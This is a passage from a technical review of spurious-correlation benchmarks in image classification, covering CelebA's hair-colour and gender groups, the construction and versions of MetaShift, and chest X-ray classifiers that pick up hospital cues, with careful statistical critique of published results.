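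Researchers can still balance the groups by discarding images. *HSFM* (2026), a paper on a training method, describes a harder version of CelebA with 5,000 training images each of blond women and non-blond men, and 100 each of blond men and non-blond women. This makes the correlation stronger and, as in Waterbirds, symmetrical. But the test set has only 100 images per group, so the scores are even less precise.

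Image generators can now also supply training data. *DDB* (2025) uses one to balance the groups, and Luo and colleagues raised worst-group accuracy from 44.6% to 85.7% with the same generative method they used on Waterbirds. Generated faces are less suitable for testing because the score depends partly on how well the generator draws a blond man.

### The original ERM results

In 2019, Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with ERM for 50 epochs. It correctly classified at least 99.9% of the training images in every group. On the test set, its average accuracy was 94.8%, but its accuracy on the worst group, blond men, was 41.1% (74 of 180 images). The other 106 images made up about a tenth of all its test errors, so classifying them correctly would have raised its average accuracy by only about half a percentage point.

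Restricting how closely the network could fit the training data did not improve accuracy on the worst group. A strong weight penalty gave 37.8%, with six fewer photographs classified correctly than without it, and stopping after one epoch gave 25.0%.

These figures are old, but recent ERM baselines are only slightly higher. Luo and colleagues report the 44.6% above, and *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports 47.7%, with an average of 94.9%. ERM did worse here than on Waterbirds, even though the correlation is weaker and the smallest group has 25 times as many training images. The class imbalance partly explains this, and doubtful hair labels may also contribute.

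### What "gender" stands for in the photographs

A network that predicts hair colour is given only the image, so it can use gender only through visible features that correlate with the "Male" label. Some of these are features of the hair. *Decompose-and-Compose* (2024) reports that 46% of the blond people in CelebA have wavy hair, compared with 29% of the others. More than 8% of people who are not blond are bald or wear a hat, compared with about 0.05% of blond people. Short hair also seemed to correlate with darker colours, but the researchers could only judge this by eye because CelebA has no label for hair length.

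A network that fails to label a blond man as blond may therefore be reacting to his short, straight hair and not to his face. Serianni, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Attention IoU*, compared heatmaps of the image regions that most affect a network's output. Blond hair and wavy hair have similar correlations with the "Male" label, yet the heatmap for blond hair was closer to the one for "Male" than the one for wavy hair was. They concluded that blond hair has a link to gender that the label counts do not capture. However, a heatmap shows only which regions the network used, so two attributes in the same region will look related even if the network uses colour for one and shape for the other.

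Group accuracies show that the network fails on blond men, but by themselves they cannot show which of these features it relies on. Researchers call the cue "gender" because that was the label they had.

### Testing group DRO with the wrong groups

A developer may have only a rough idea of the spurious attribute. Sagawa and colleagues simulated this by withholding the "Male" label from group DRO and supplying "Wearing Lipstick" as a proxy, along with four distractors: "Eyeglasses", "Smiling", "Double Chin" and "Oval Face". These five attributes and the hair label, each with two values, make $2^6 = 64$ groups. Group DRO minimised the worst loss over these 64 groups, and the researchers then measured accuracy on the original four groups, defined by hair colour and gender.

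| Training (all with a strong weight penalty) | Worst-group accuracy | Blond men classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 37.8% | 68 of 180 |
| Group DRO, 64 imperfect groups | 78.9% | 142 of 180 |
| Group DRO, the four correct groups | 86.7% | 156 of 180 |

The last column gives the percentages as numbers of photographs. Using the imperfect groups kept 84% of the gain over ERM. The loss is 14 photographs, or about two standard errors, so its size is uncertain.

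Lipstick is a close proxy for gender in CelebA. Park and He (2026), in *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA*, report a correlation of −0.789 between wearing lipstick and the "Male" label, and *SwordBench* counts 76,437 lipstick wearers in the training set. These figures imply that almost nobody labelled "Male" wears lipstick and that about one woman in five goes without. If that also holds for blond women, some 4,500 of them share the group "blond, no lipstick" with the 1,387 blond men. A model can reach a low loss on this group and still fail on some of the men in it, which may explain part of the drop.

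The result is good evidence that group DRO tolerates irrelevant attributes and a proxy this strong, but it says little about a weak proxy.

### How reliable the labels are

One of the four distractors, "Oval Face", was close to noise. In *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*, Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022) had two people independently label the same 1,000 CelebA images. The two disagreed about "Oval Face" on 466 images, "Wearing Lipstick" on 133, "Blond Hair" on 101 and "Male" on 23. A professional labelling company produced CelebA's own labels, and the dataset's creators published no account of the instructions or of any checks.

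Wu and colleagues also found 5,068 pairs of images in CelebA that show the same photograph, sometimes edited differently. The company's hair labels contradicted each other on 112 pairs, or 2.2%, well below the 10.1% disagreement between the two annotators. This may be because each labeller is fairly consistent but people differ about where blond begins. Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues had already pointed out in *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias* (2019) that hair colour is continuous and that the yes-or-no boundary depends on the annotators and their instructions.

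Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, have revealed more doubtful cases. In *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024), one such model disagreed with the hair label on 1,679 of 3,839 borderline images. *SpurLens* (2025) found that where another model disagreed with the label, the true colour was often unclear even to people.

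Estimates for the dataset as a whole vary with what the researchers counted:

- *MAAD-Face* (2020) had people recheck individual labels and put their correctness at 0.85.
- *Identifying Incorrect Annotations in Multi-Label Classification Data* (2022) judged 15 of 100 random images to be mislabelled, which suggests about 30,000 in all.
- *A Quantitative Analysis of Labeling Issues in the CelebA Dataset* (2022) estimated that at least a third of the images have one or more wrong labels, and doubted that CelebA is suitable as a general benchmark for imbalanced classification.

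None of these figures is an error rate for blond hair. Wu and colleagues did not estimate one either, because they audited only attributes on which their annotators had agreed at least 95% of the time.

#### Errors in the smallest group

The evidence on the "Male" label is mixed. *Comparing Human and Machine Bias in Face Recognition* (2021) describes CelebA's gender labels as often wrong. In the duplicate pairs, however, "Male" was the most consistent of the 40 attributes, with 12 contradictions. Consistent labels can still be wrong, and Wu and colleagues' audit found errors in 4.2% of images labelled "male" and 0.18% of the rest.

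Even a few such errors could matter for a group as small as blond men. If 4.2% of the 68,261 training images labelled male show women, that is about 2,900 images. If those women are blond as often as other women in CelebA, about 700 of the 1,387 images labelled as blond men show women. This is a rough extrapolation from 21 errors in a sample of 500, and the real number could be much lower, but someone would have to look through the 1,387 photographs to find it.

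Jo and colleagues tested the effect of wrong hair labels by flipping training labels at random. With 10% flipped, the worst-group accuracy of group DRO fell from 89.3% to 66.9%, and with 30% it fell to 54.8%. This may be because flipping a tenth of the labels relabels about 6,700 non-blond men as blond, five times the number of blond men who keep their correct label. If the groups follow the flipped labels, group DRO then concentrates on a group made up mostly of errors. Jo and colleagues' own method, which weights training images by their similarity to a small set of correctly labelled ones, still reached 78.2% with 30% flipped. Real labelling errors cluster on ambiguous hair, so these results from random flips indicate how fragile group DRO is but don't measure the damage from errors in the original CelebA labels.

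### The objection to the gender label

In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) write that CelebA "should not be used for benchmarking" because the task links hair colour to a binary gender label assigned by an outside annotator, which reinforces views of gender that could harm non-binary and gender-nonconforming people. CelebA nevertheless passed the paper's validity tests, and by their measure the spurious correlation adds more difficulty there than in any of the ten other benchmarks.

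They cite Denton and colleagues, whose position was narrower. Denton and colleagues used CelebA to study a smile classifier, altering faces with an image generator to see whether, for example, a beard changed the prediction. They declined to alter faces along the "Male" attribute, arguing that the label treats gender as binary and obvious to the eye, and that celebrities show a narrow range of gender expression, so the altered pictures would mostly reproduce stereotypes. However, they did use the label to balance the images from which they derived the other alterations. Their argument supports caution in what researchers present as gender, but does not by itself establish that nobody should use the dataset.

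The problem extends beyond CelebA. Privacy International's *Facial recognition research erases trans and nonbinary people* summarises Os Keyes's review of 58 papers from 30 years of facial recognition research. The researchers treated gender as binary more than 90% of the time and as unchangeable more than 70%.

One argument for keeping a gender label is that researchers need it to discover that a classifier fails on blond men, and dropping it would hide the failure without correcting it. This argument is strong for auditing a system that people will use, but weaker for CelebA, where hair colour is mainly a convenient example for comparing training methods and another pair of attributes might work as well.

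Nobody seems to have published a direct reply to Bell and colleagues, and researchers have continued to use the task. *HSFM* calls CelebA a standard benchmark, and Luo and colleagues report results on it, as do Jo and colleagues. Delzer and Bender use the same two labels but subsample the images to control the group sizes.

Some researchers have changed their wording instead. *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (2026) uses "sex" rather than "gender" because it concerns biological traits, but concedes that a binary label can't fully represent them. Park and He write "female-perceived" and "male-perceived" and say that the labels record neither biological sex nor identity. Park and He's wording fits the data better, since the labels describe how people look in photographs.

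Denton and colleagues recommend altering only observable facial characteristics. A hair-colour benchmark could follow the same principle by using a spurious attribute such as wavy hair. Lipstick would be a poor choice, because it correlates so strongly with the "Male" label that the groups would still largely separate women from men.

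## MetaShift: photographs sorted by their context tags

*MetaShift* (Liang and Zou, 2022) sorts photographs of each kind of object by context. It draws on Visual Genome, a collection of more than 100,000 photographs, each with a list of the objects in it. A photograph of a cat, for example, may also have the tags "sink" and "faucet". A researcher can train a classifier on cats in some contexts and test it on cats in others. The pictures are ordinary photographs, unlike the composites in Waterbirds, and their tags give a researcher more contexts to vary than CelebA's labels, which describe faces.

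MetaShift contains 12,868 sets of photographs in 410 classes, with an average of 31.4 sets per class and 200.4 photographs per set. Liang and Zou drew on 1,853 contexts, of which 1,702 are objects, 37 are general settings such as "indoors", "rainy" or "beach", and 114 are properties of the object itself, such as "orange" for a cat. NICO, an earlier collection that relied on hand-written search phrases, has 190 sets in 19 classes.

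The sets overlap heavily. MetaShift has 12,868 sets with an average of 200.4 photographs each, or about 2.6 million in total, but only 113,018 of those photographs are distinct, so each one appears in about 23 sets on average. MetaShift therefore offers many ways to divide one collection, and its sets are not independent samples.

### Subsets and their overlaps

Liang and Zou build the subsets one class at a time. For cats, a program takes every photograph that contains a cat and makes one subset for each additional tag, such as cat(sink) or cat(fence). It then discards subsets below a minimum size, such as 25 photographs. The released file lists 17,938 candidate subsets. According to MetaShift's *Getting Started* guide, 13,543 of them have more than 25 valid images, slightly more than the number of subsets in the paper.

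Many of these subsets show nearly the same scene, because a photograph with a faucet usually has a sink in it too. The second step records this in a graph for each class. Every subset is a node, and the weight of the edge between two subsets $X$ and $Y$ is their overlap coefficient:

$$\text{overlap}(X,Y) = \frac{|X \cap Y|}{\min(|X|,|Y|)}$$

In an invented example, 80 photographs show a cat with a sink, 40 show a cat with a faucet, and 30 show a cat with both. The overlap coefficient is 30/40 = 0.75. Dividing by the number of distinct photographs in the two subsets would give only 30/90 = 0.33. The choice of denominator matters most for small subsets, because a subset entirely inside a larger one gets a coefficient of 1 however small it is.

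The program removes edges with low weights, for example below 0.1. Suppose there are also 100 photographs of a cat with a shelf, of which 8 include a faucet and 6 include a sink. The program keeps the edge between the faucet and shelf subsets, which has a weight of 8/40 = 0.2, but removes the edge between the sink and shelf subsets, which has a weight of 6/80 = 0.075.

### Distances between contexts

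The third step turns the graph into distances, so that a researcher can choose a mild or a severe shift. It assigns each subset $i$ a point $x_i$ in a space of $K$ dimensions and places strongly connected subsets close together. If $A_{ij}$ is the edge weight and the points are the rows of a matrix $X$, the method, called spectral embedding, solves

$$\min_{X} \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\,\lVert x_i - x_j \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad X^\top \mathbf{1} = 0,\;\; X^\top X = I$$

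Without the constraints, the best solution would put every point in the same place. The condition $X^\top \mathbf{1} = 0$ centres the points on the origin, and $X^\top X = I$ forces them to spread out. The solution comes from the graph's Laplacian matrix, $L = D - A$, where $D$ is the diagonal matrix of each node's total edge weight. Its smallest eigenvalue is zero and carries no information, so the method uses the eigenvectors of the next $K$ eigenvalues. The distance between two subsets is the straight-line distance between their points.

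In the invented example, a one-dimensional embedding places the sink at 0.497, the faucet at 0.313 and the shelf at −0.810. The sink is therefore 0.18 from the faucet and 1.31 from the shelf. The sink and shelf subsets have no edge between them, so the overlap coefficient alone could not give the distance between those two. In the embedding, that distance is calculated through the faucet subset, which has edges to both.

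The published distances don't quite fit these formulas. Under the condition $X^\top X = I$, no two points can be more than $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ apart, but Liang and Zou report distances of up to 1.52. Their code presumably rescales the points in a way the paper doesn't mention. The distances are safest to use as a ranking of contexts within one class.

### What a person still decides

In the fourth step, the researcher builds a training set and a test set from the subsets. The two sets can contain the same subsets in different proportions, which produces subpopulation shift, or different subsets, which tests domain generalisation. A photograph of a dog on grass with a frisbee belongs to both dog(grass) and dog(frisbee), so the researcher must also remove any training photograph that appears in the test set.

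Software can carry out the first three steps for all 410 classes once someone sets the size threshold, the edge threshold and the number of dimensions. But the graph does not identify which contexts are spurious. A person still chooses the two classes to tell apart, the contexts for training and testing, and the share of each group. The tags came from paid crowd workers.

The best-known MetaShift test, on cats and dogs indoors and outdoors, hardly needs the graph. Liang and Zou chose the general tags "indoors" and "outdoors" as the spurious attribute, much as Sagawa and colleagues chose "Male" in CelebA.

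Liang and Zou had to use more judgement to repeat the test on COCO, another photograph collection. They merged COCO's categories for indoor objects, kitchens, electronics, appliances and furniture into "indoor", and those for outdoor objects, vehicles and sports into "outdoor". A dog beside a garden chair could therefore be classed as indoor, because chairs are furniture.

### Cats indoors and dogs outdoors

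The training set for the original test has 1,700 photographs. Most show a cat indoors or a dog outdoors, and the minority groups are cats outdoors and dogs indoors. Liang and Zou kept the total fixed and cut the two minority groups' combined share from 12% (about 204 photographs) to 6% (about 102) and then to 1% (about 17). The test set has 576 photographs, about 144 from each of the four groups.

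They compared ERM and group DRO with three methods that try to make a network's features less dependent on the domain, which here means the context:

- Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) penalises features for which the best final classifier differs between domains.
- CORAL penalises differences between domains in the means and covariances of the features.
- CDANN uses adversarial training to penalise differences between the features of different domains.

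The table gives worst-group accuracy, with the corresponding number of correct photographs out of 144 in brackets.

| Method | 12% minority | 6% minority | 1% minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 71.5% (103) | 70.1% (101) | 56.2% (81) |
| IRM | 72.9% (105) | 71.5% (103) | 52.8% (76) |
| Group DRO | 70.1% (101) | 71.5% (103) | 57.6% (83) |
| CORAL | 66.7% (96) | 69.4% (100) | 59.7% (86) |
| CDANN | 75.0% (108) | 70.1% (101) | 62.5% (90) |

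ERM's worst-group accuracy fell by 15.3 percentage points as the minority share shrank, while its average accuracy fell by about half as much, from 84.0% to 75.9%.

#### Are the differences larger than chance?

The standard error of an accuracy $a$ measured on $n$ photographs is $\sqrt{a(1-a)/n}$. With 144 photographs, that is 3.8 points for ERM's 71.5% and 4.1 points for its 56.2%. If we treat the two measurements as independent, the 15.3-point drop between them has a standard error of about 5.6 points. The drop is 2.7 times that, so it is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

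The differences between methods are much weaker evidence. With a 6% minority, all five methods are within three photographs of one another. With a 1% minority, CDANN beats ERM by nine photographs, or 6.3 points, only slightly more than one standard error. The table's largest gap between two methods with the same minority share, 9.7 points between CDANN and IRM at 1%, is only about 1.7 standard errors.

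These calculations cover only the variation from the choice of test photographs. Another training run, or a different 17 minority photographs, would add more. Every score in the table matches a whole number of photographs out of 144, which suggests that each comes from a single run, since an average over several runs usually wouldn't. Measured worst-group accuracy also tends to be too low, because it is the lowest of four noisy measurements. For a network that was 75% accurate on all four groups, it would be about 71% on average.

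Liang and Zou conclude that the other methods typically beat ERM on the worst group, although none wins consistently. In their table, the other methods beat ERM in seven comparisons, lose in four and tie in one. These results support their finding that there is no consistent winner, but they are too close to an even split to support "typically".

#### An ERM baseline that favours rare groups

The gaps might also be small because the network trained with ERM sees photographs from rare domains more often than their share of the data would imply. Liang and Zou used DomainBed, a shared code base for comparing training methods, and they note that its version of ERM "implicitly up-samples minority domains during training". They kept this version for consistency with earlier work.

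So the method labelled "ERM" in the table does not minimise the plain average loss. How much it differs depends on how the code divides the photographs into domains. The guide's example commands set the number of domains to two. If these were the majority and minority groups, and each supplied half the training images, then with a 1% minority each of the 17 minority photographs would be sampled 99 times as often as a majority photograph. On Waterbirds, sampling the groups equally gave a much higher worst-group accuracy than ERM, so plain ERM would probably have scored below 56.2% here, and the other methods would have looked more useful by comparison.

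Liang and Zou used DomainBed's default settings for every method, which also put group DRO at a disadvantage, because Sagawa and colleagues found that it worked best with carefully chosen regularisation. A developer who tuned the methods might see larger differences between them.

#### Two repetitions

Liang and Zou repeated the experiment with eight more animals in the task but measured accuracy only on cats and dogs. They also ran the version based on COCO, with 3,000 training and 524 test photographs.

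| Version | ERM, largest minority share | ERM, 1% minority | Best other method, 1% minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs | 71.5% | 56.2% | 62.5% (CDANN) |
| Ten animals | 64.6% | 33.9% | 56.7% (CDANN) |
| Cats and dogs from COCO | 72.2% | 45.2% | 56.5% (CORAL) |

The largest minority share is 12% in the first two versions and 13% in the COCO version. ERM's worst-group accuracy falls steeply in all three, so the harm from rarity is the best-supported result of the set. Only the ten-animal version shows a clear gap between methods. ERM's score there is 18 points below group DRO's 52.0% and 23 points below CDANN's. The gap with CDANN is more than three standard errors if the groups are about as large as in the original test.

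The ranking of the methods is less stable. CORAL had the lowest worst-group accuracy with a 12% minority in the original test (66.7%) but the highest with a 13% minority in the COCO version (80.9%).

#### Missing and wrong tags

The tags are incomplete, so some photographs will be in the wrong group. Liang and Zou argue that this noise makes the tests more realistic, because few people would collect only indoor photographs of dogs. This is a reasonable defence of noise in the training set, but noise in the test set is harder to defend because it changes what the scores measure. If some of the "indoor" dogs are really outdoors, a network that relies on outdoor backgrounds to recognise dogs will get those photographs right, and its measured accuracy on indoor dogs will be too high.

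### Dogs on shelves

In the distance experiment, the test contexts never appear in training. For cats and dogs, Liang and Zou always took the cat training photographs from cat(sofa) and cat(bed) and tested on 129 photographs of dogs with shelves. They changed only the source of the dog training photographs, keeping the training set at 400 images.

| Dogs in training | Distance from dog(shelf) | ERM accuracy |
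|---|---|---|
| With cabinets and beds | 0.44 | 84.4% |
| With bags and boxes | 0.71 | 60.5% |
| With benches and bikes | 1.12 | 35.7% |
| With boats and surfboards | 1.43 | 24.0% |

This test set has no cats, so the accuracy of 24.0% is the share of photographs that the network labels "dog". A network that couldn't tell the animals apart would score 100% if it always answered "dog" and 0% if it always answered "cat". An accuracy below 50% is therefore not necessarily worse than guessing, which gives 50% on any mixture of cats and dogs only if the guesser picks each answer equally often.

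All the cats in the training photographs were on or near indoor furniture, while the dogs in the last row were with boats and surfboards, mostly outdoors. A shelf looks more like the cats' surroundings, so a network that relied on the background would tend to label a dog with a shelf "cat". If it used only the background and labelled 76% of all photographs with shelves "cat", it would be right on 24% of the dogs and 76% of the cats, or exactly 50% of an equal mixture. The published score is therefore consistent with a network that relies entirely on the background, but it can't establish this without results for cats on shelves. The released code creates a folder of such cats, so another researcher could test this.

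The ERM results for the other three pairs also fall as the distance grows:

| Pair | Test photographs | Nearest training context | Farthest training context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bus and truck | 161 trucks with airplanes | 95.0% (distance 0.81) | 60.9% (1.52) |
| Elephant and horse | 140 horses with barns | 96.4% (0.44) | 72.9% (1.44) |
| Bowl and cup | 375 cups with coffee | 88.8% (0.16) | 27.6% (1.31) |

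Accuracy falls at every step in all four pairs, which is good evidence that the distances order the contexts sensibly. However, they do not predict accuracy across pairs. At a distance of about 1.44, the network correctly classifies 72.9% of the horses but only 24.0% of the dogs. One likely reason is that elephants and horses look less alike than cats and dogs, so the network depends less on the background. Accuracy also depends on the contexts assigned to the other class, because they determine which label the network associates with a barn or a shelf, and the distance does not reflect them.

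As Liang and Zou also report, ERM scored highest at the smallest distance in every pair, but its lead over the next method was only one image for dogs, one for trucks, three for horses and two for cups. At the largest distance ERM never came first, and the best method varied between pairs. The clearest case is cups, where IRM scored 40.4% and ERM 27.6%, a gap of nearly four standard errors.

### Which photographs help which

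The tags also let researchers study how a network learns from each context. Liang and Zou trained a network on 26 subsets of cat and dog photographs, using 50 photographs from each, and kept another 22 subsets for evaluation. After every training step, they measured how the loss had changed on each evaluation subset. They then used linear regression to estimate how much each training subset had contributed to the change.

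Training on indoor dogs tended to raise the loss on indoor cats, and vice versa. We would expect this if the network treats an indoor setting as evidence for "cat", because photographs of indoor dogs weaken that evidence. Performance on dog(animal), a subset of mostly outdoor photographs that was absent from training, improved most after training on indoor dogs such as dog(sheet), not on outdoor dogs such as dog(truck). Liang and Zou suggest that conflicting examples force the network to learn features that work in more than one setting. If so, minority photographs may help even on groups other than their own. But the claim rests on one evaluation subset, and they offer it only as a possibility.

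Two subsets, cat(faucet) and dog(frisbee), had little effect on any other subset. Liang and Zou suspected that these were too easy for the network to learn much from, so they removed both from training and tested on them. Accuracy was 98.1% and 96.6%, which fits their explanation. Accuracy could also be high because other training subsets showed almost the same scenes, such as cat(sink) for cat(faucet).

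### Several tests called MetaShift

Liang and Zou designed MetaShift as a source of many tests, and later researchers have built different ones from it. Papers often report a result "on MetaShift" as if it were a single test.

#### The indoor and outdoor version in Yang and colleagues' benchmark

Yang and colleagues also use photographs of cats and dogs indoors and outdoors, but not the 1,700 from the original test. They started from the "unmixed" version in the released code. According to the guide, the "mixed" version reproduces the published experiment, while the unmixed version puts each of the four groups in a separate folder. The unmixed training folders hold only indoor cats and outdoor dogs, and the test folders hold only outdoor cats and indoor dogs, so anyone who used the folders as they stand would be testing a model on subgroups it had not seen in training.

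Yang and colleagues seem to have divided the photographs again, because they describe cats as "more likely" to be indoors, which implies that some training cats are outdoors. *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (To, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) uses the same division and lists 2,276 training, 349 validation and 874 test photographs. These are almost exactly 65%, 10% and 25% of the total, as a random split of the pooled folders would produce. If the split was random, the test groups have roughly the same proportions as in training and are not balanced. The paper nevertheless recommends the dataset for testing unseen combinations of objects and contexts, which describes the original folders better than a random split.

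ERM reaches 82.1% on the worst group in this version, with a spread of 0.8 points. To and colleagues trained an ERM network for longer, with more varied image cropping and flipping, and got 80.0% on the worst group and 93.2% on average. Both worst-group scores are above the 71.5% that Liang and Zou report for the easiest setting of their test. Several differences could explain this, including more training photographs, a larger network (ResNet-50 instead of ResNet-18) and possibly a larger minority share.

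This version also seems less sensitive to choices made in training. Yang and colleagues found that stopping at the highest overall validation accuracy lowered worst-group accuracy by 1.9 points relative to the best possible stopping point, compared with 18.6 points on CelebA. Most training methods score within a few points of ERM here, so the test does little to distinguish them.

#### The sofa, bed, bench and bike version

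*Discover and Cure* (Wu, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) uses a test closer to the distance experiment. In the training photographs, cats always appear with sofas or beds and dogs with benches or bikes, while every validation and test photograph contains a shelf.

| Group | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat with sofa | 231 | 0 | 0 |
| Cat with bed | 380 | 0 | 0 |
| Dog with bench | 145 | 0 | 0 |
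| Dog with bike | 367 | 0 | 0 |
| Cat with shelf | 0 | 34 | 201 |
| Dog with shelf | 0 | 47 | 259 |
| All | 1,123 | 81 | 460 |

Koh and colleagues would call this domain generalisation. The surrounding object also predicts the label perfectly in training, whereas the background in Waterbirds is right 95% of the time. A network that predicted "cat" for sofas and beds and "dog" for benches and bikes would make no training errors in any group, so group DRO would have no failing group to emphasise. The only evidence in training that a bed does not define a cat is that some cats are on sofas instead.

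Wu, Yuksekgonul and colleagues report that ERM averaged 72.9% accuracy and scored 62.1% on the worst group, with a spread of 4.8 points. Group DRO scored 66.0% on the worst group, a gain smaller than ERM's spread. Their own method, which blends generated pictures of suspect objects into the training photographs of other classes, scored 73.5% on the worst group.

Yazdan Parast, Azam and Akhtar (2025), in *Leveraging Text-to-Image Generation for Handling Spurious Correlation* (also circulated as *DDB*), likewise use a version in which cats and dogs appear with particular background objects. Yadav, Sharma and Yadav (2026), in *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning*, use the same division of the photographs and list the group sizes shown in the table above. They report worst-group accuracy of 61.3% for ERM and 81.7% for their own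 method, which generates new backgrounds for each animal and trains the network to represent the animal the same way against all of them.

All 81 validation photographs in this version come from the test context, so methods tuned on them benefit from information about shelves. Last-layer retraining may gain more, because it normally refits the final classifier on validation images and would here train on photographs with shelves. It scores 72.8% in the comparison by Yadav and colleagues.

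#### Comparing the scores

The main versions differ in nearly everything except the two animals:

| Version | Training photographs | Test photographs | ERM score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and Zou, indoors and outdoors | 1,700, with 12%, 6% or 1% minority | 576, balanced | 71.5%, 70.1% or 56.2% (worst group) |
| Yang and colleagues, indoors and outdoors | 2,276 | 874 | 82.1% (worst group) |
| Liang and Zou, shelf | 400 | 129, all dogs | 84.4% to 24.0% (dogs only) |
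| Wu, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, shelf | 1,123 | 460, cats and dogs | 62.1% (worst group) |

Even the two shelf tests are not comparable. One setting of Liang and Zou's experiment has the same contexts as the later version, with cats on sofas and beds and dogs with benches and bikes. ERM classified 35.7% of the dogs correctly in that setting, but its worst-group accuracy in the later version is about 62%, so its accuracy on dogs there must be at least that high. The later training set is almost three times as large, and the test sets include different numbers of dogs. The same training method can also score very differently on the two main versions in current use. LISA, which trains on blends of pairs of images, has a worst-group accuracy of 79.0% in Yang and colleagues' benchmark and 59.8% in the later shelf test.

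When two methods are tested on different versions of MetaShift, which one looks better can therefore depend on how their scores are compared. To and colleagues report 91.7% on the worst group for their method when it has group labels for the validation set, ten points more than the 81.7% that Yadav and colleagues report for theirs. But the method of To and colleagues gains about 10 points over the ERM score on its own version, while that of Yadav and colleagues gains about 20. Neither comparison settles which method is better, because the versions differ in difficulty and in how much room they leave for improvement.

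The number of versions could easily grow, because the loading program described in Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for MetaShift* lets users choose the classes and change the minimum subset size. It can also sort the animals by their own attributes, and the defaults include orange cats and jumping dogs. The program puts all the photographs in a single training set, so each user has to decide how to divide them.

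## Chest X-rays: classifiers that recognise the hospital or the treatment

Hospitals take chest X-rays to treat patients, so nobody decides which cue will go with which disease, whereas Sagawa and colleagues chose which backgrounds to paste their birds onto. Correlations still arise because hospitals differ in their scanners and in how ill their patients are, and because doctors treat what they find. Three studies published between 2018 and 2021 found classifiers relying on such correlations.

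### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, tested whether networks trained at one hospital work at another. They used 112,120 X-rays from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital and 3,807 from a network of hospitals in Indiana. The pneumonia rates in the three datasets were 1.2%, 34.2% and 1.0%, respectively. They kept the Indiana X-rays for testing.

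The table gives the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which is the probability that the network scores a randomly chosen image with pneumonia higher than a randomly chosen image without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Training images | NIH test | Mount Sinai test | Both tests pooled | Indiana test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
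| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Each single-hospital network did worse at the other large hospital than at its own. The network trained on both reached 0.931 on the pooled test, although within each hospital it was about as good as a network trained there alone. The difference in pneumonia rates explains how this is possible. Suppose a rule ignores the image and ranks every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient. If a share $p$ of the images with pneumonia and a share $q$ of the others come from Mount Sinai, and ties count as half, then

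$$\text{AUC} = p(1-q) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[pq + (1-p)(1-q)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{p-q}{2}$$

In the full data $p$ is 0.915 and $q$ is 0.201, which gives an AUC of 0.857. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for this rule on their test images. In about 73% of the pairs used to compute the pooled AUC, the patient with pneumonia is from Mount Sinai and the patient without it is from NIH. To reach 0.931, the network must have ranked nearly all of these pairs correctly, which it could do by recognising the hospital alone.

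Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify the hospital each X-ray came from, and it was right on 22,050 of 22,062 NIH test images and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. One clue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right. But when the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

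Training on images from a single hospital doesn't remove the problem. Another network identified whether Mount Sinai's portable X-rays came from the wards or the emergency department, with no errors in 6,254 test images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were in inverted colours, which the researchers noticed only when they looked through them afterwards.

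#### Changing only the pneumonia rates

The hospitals differ in many ways besides their pneumonia rates. To isolate the effect of the rates, Zech and colleagues drew five sets of patients, each with 10,000 from NIH, 10,000 from Mount Sinai and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. They varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at NIH | Rate at Mount Sinai | AUC, both hospitals pooled | AUC, Indiana |
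|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more strongly hospital and pneumonia were correlated, the better the network scored on the pooled test. This is strong evidence that an ordinary held-out test can overstate how well a network detects pneumonia. There is weaker evidence that the correlation also makes a network worse at a new hospital. Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the 95% confidence intervals for its highest and lowest scores in this table overlap (0.645–0.819 and 0.552–0.730). In the original data, the network trained on both hospitals even had the highest Indiana score of the three networks.

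#### When the hospital is real evidence

A patient's hospital does bear on the chance of pneumonia, unlike the background in Waterbirds, which has no bearing on what the bird is. Most of the Mount Sinai images were portable scans of inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, while all the Indiana patients were outpatients. The odds of pneumonia are about 43 times as high for an image from Mount Sinai as for one from NIH. Doctors consider how common a disease is among their patients, so a network that does the same is not obviously making a mistake.

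There are still good reasons to object to a classifier using these cues. A doctor at Mount Sinai needs to know which patients there have pneumonia. Since they are all at the same hospital, that cue can help set the overall level of the predicted probabilities, but it can't help rank the patients. The cue also partly reflects how the images were labelled. Zech and colleagues' software counted a Mount Sinai image as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than at the other two sites. If a network responds to signs of a portable scanner, its predictions may only reflect the judgement of the doctor who ordered the scan.

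### Collapsed lungs that doctors had already treated

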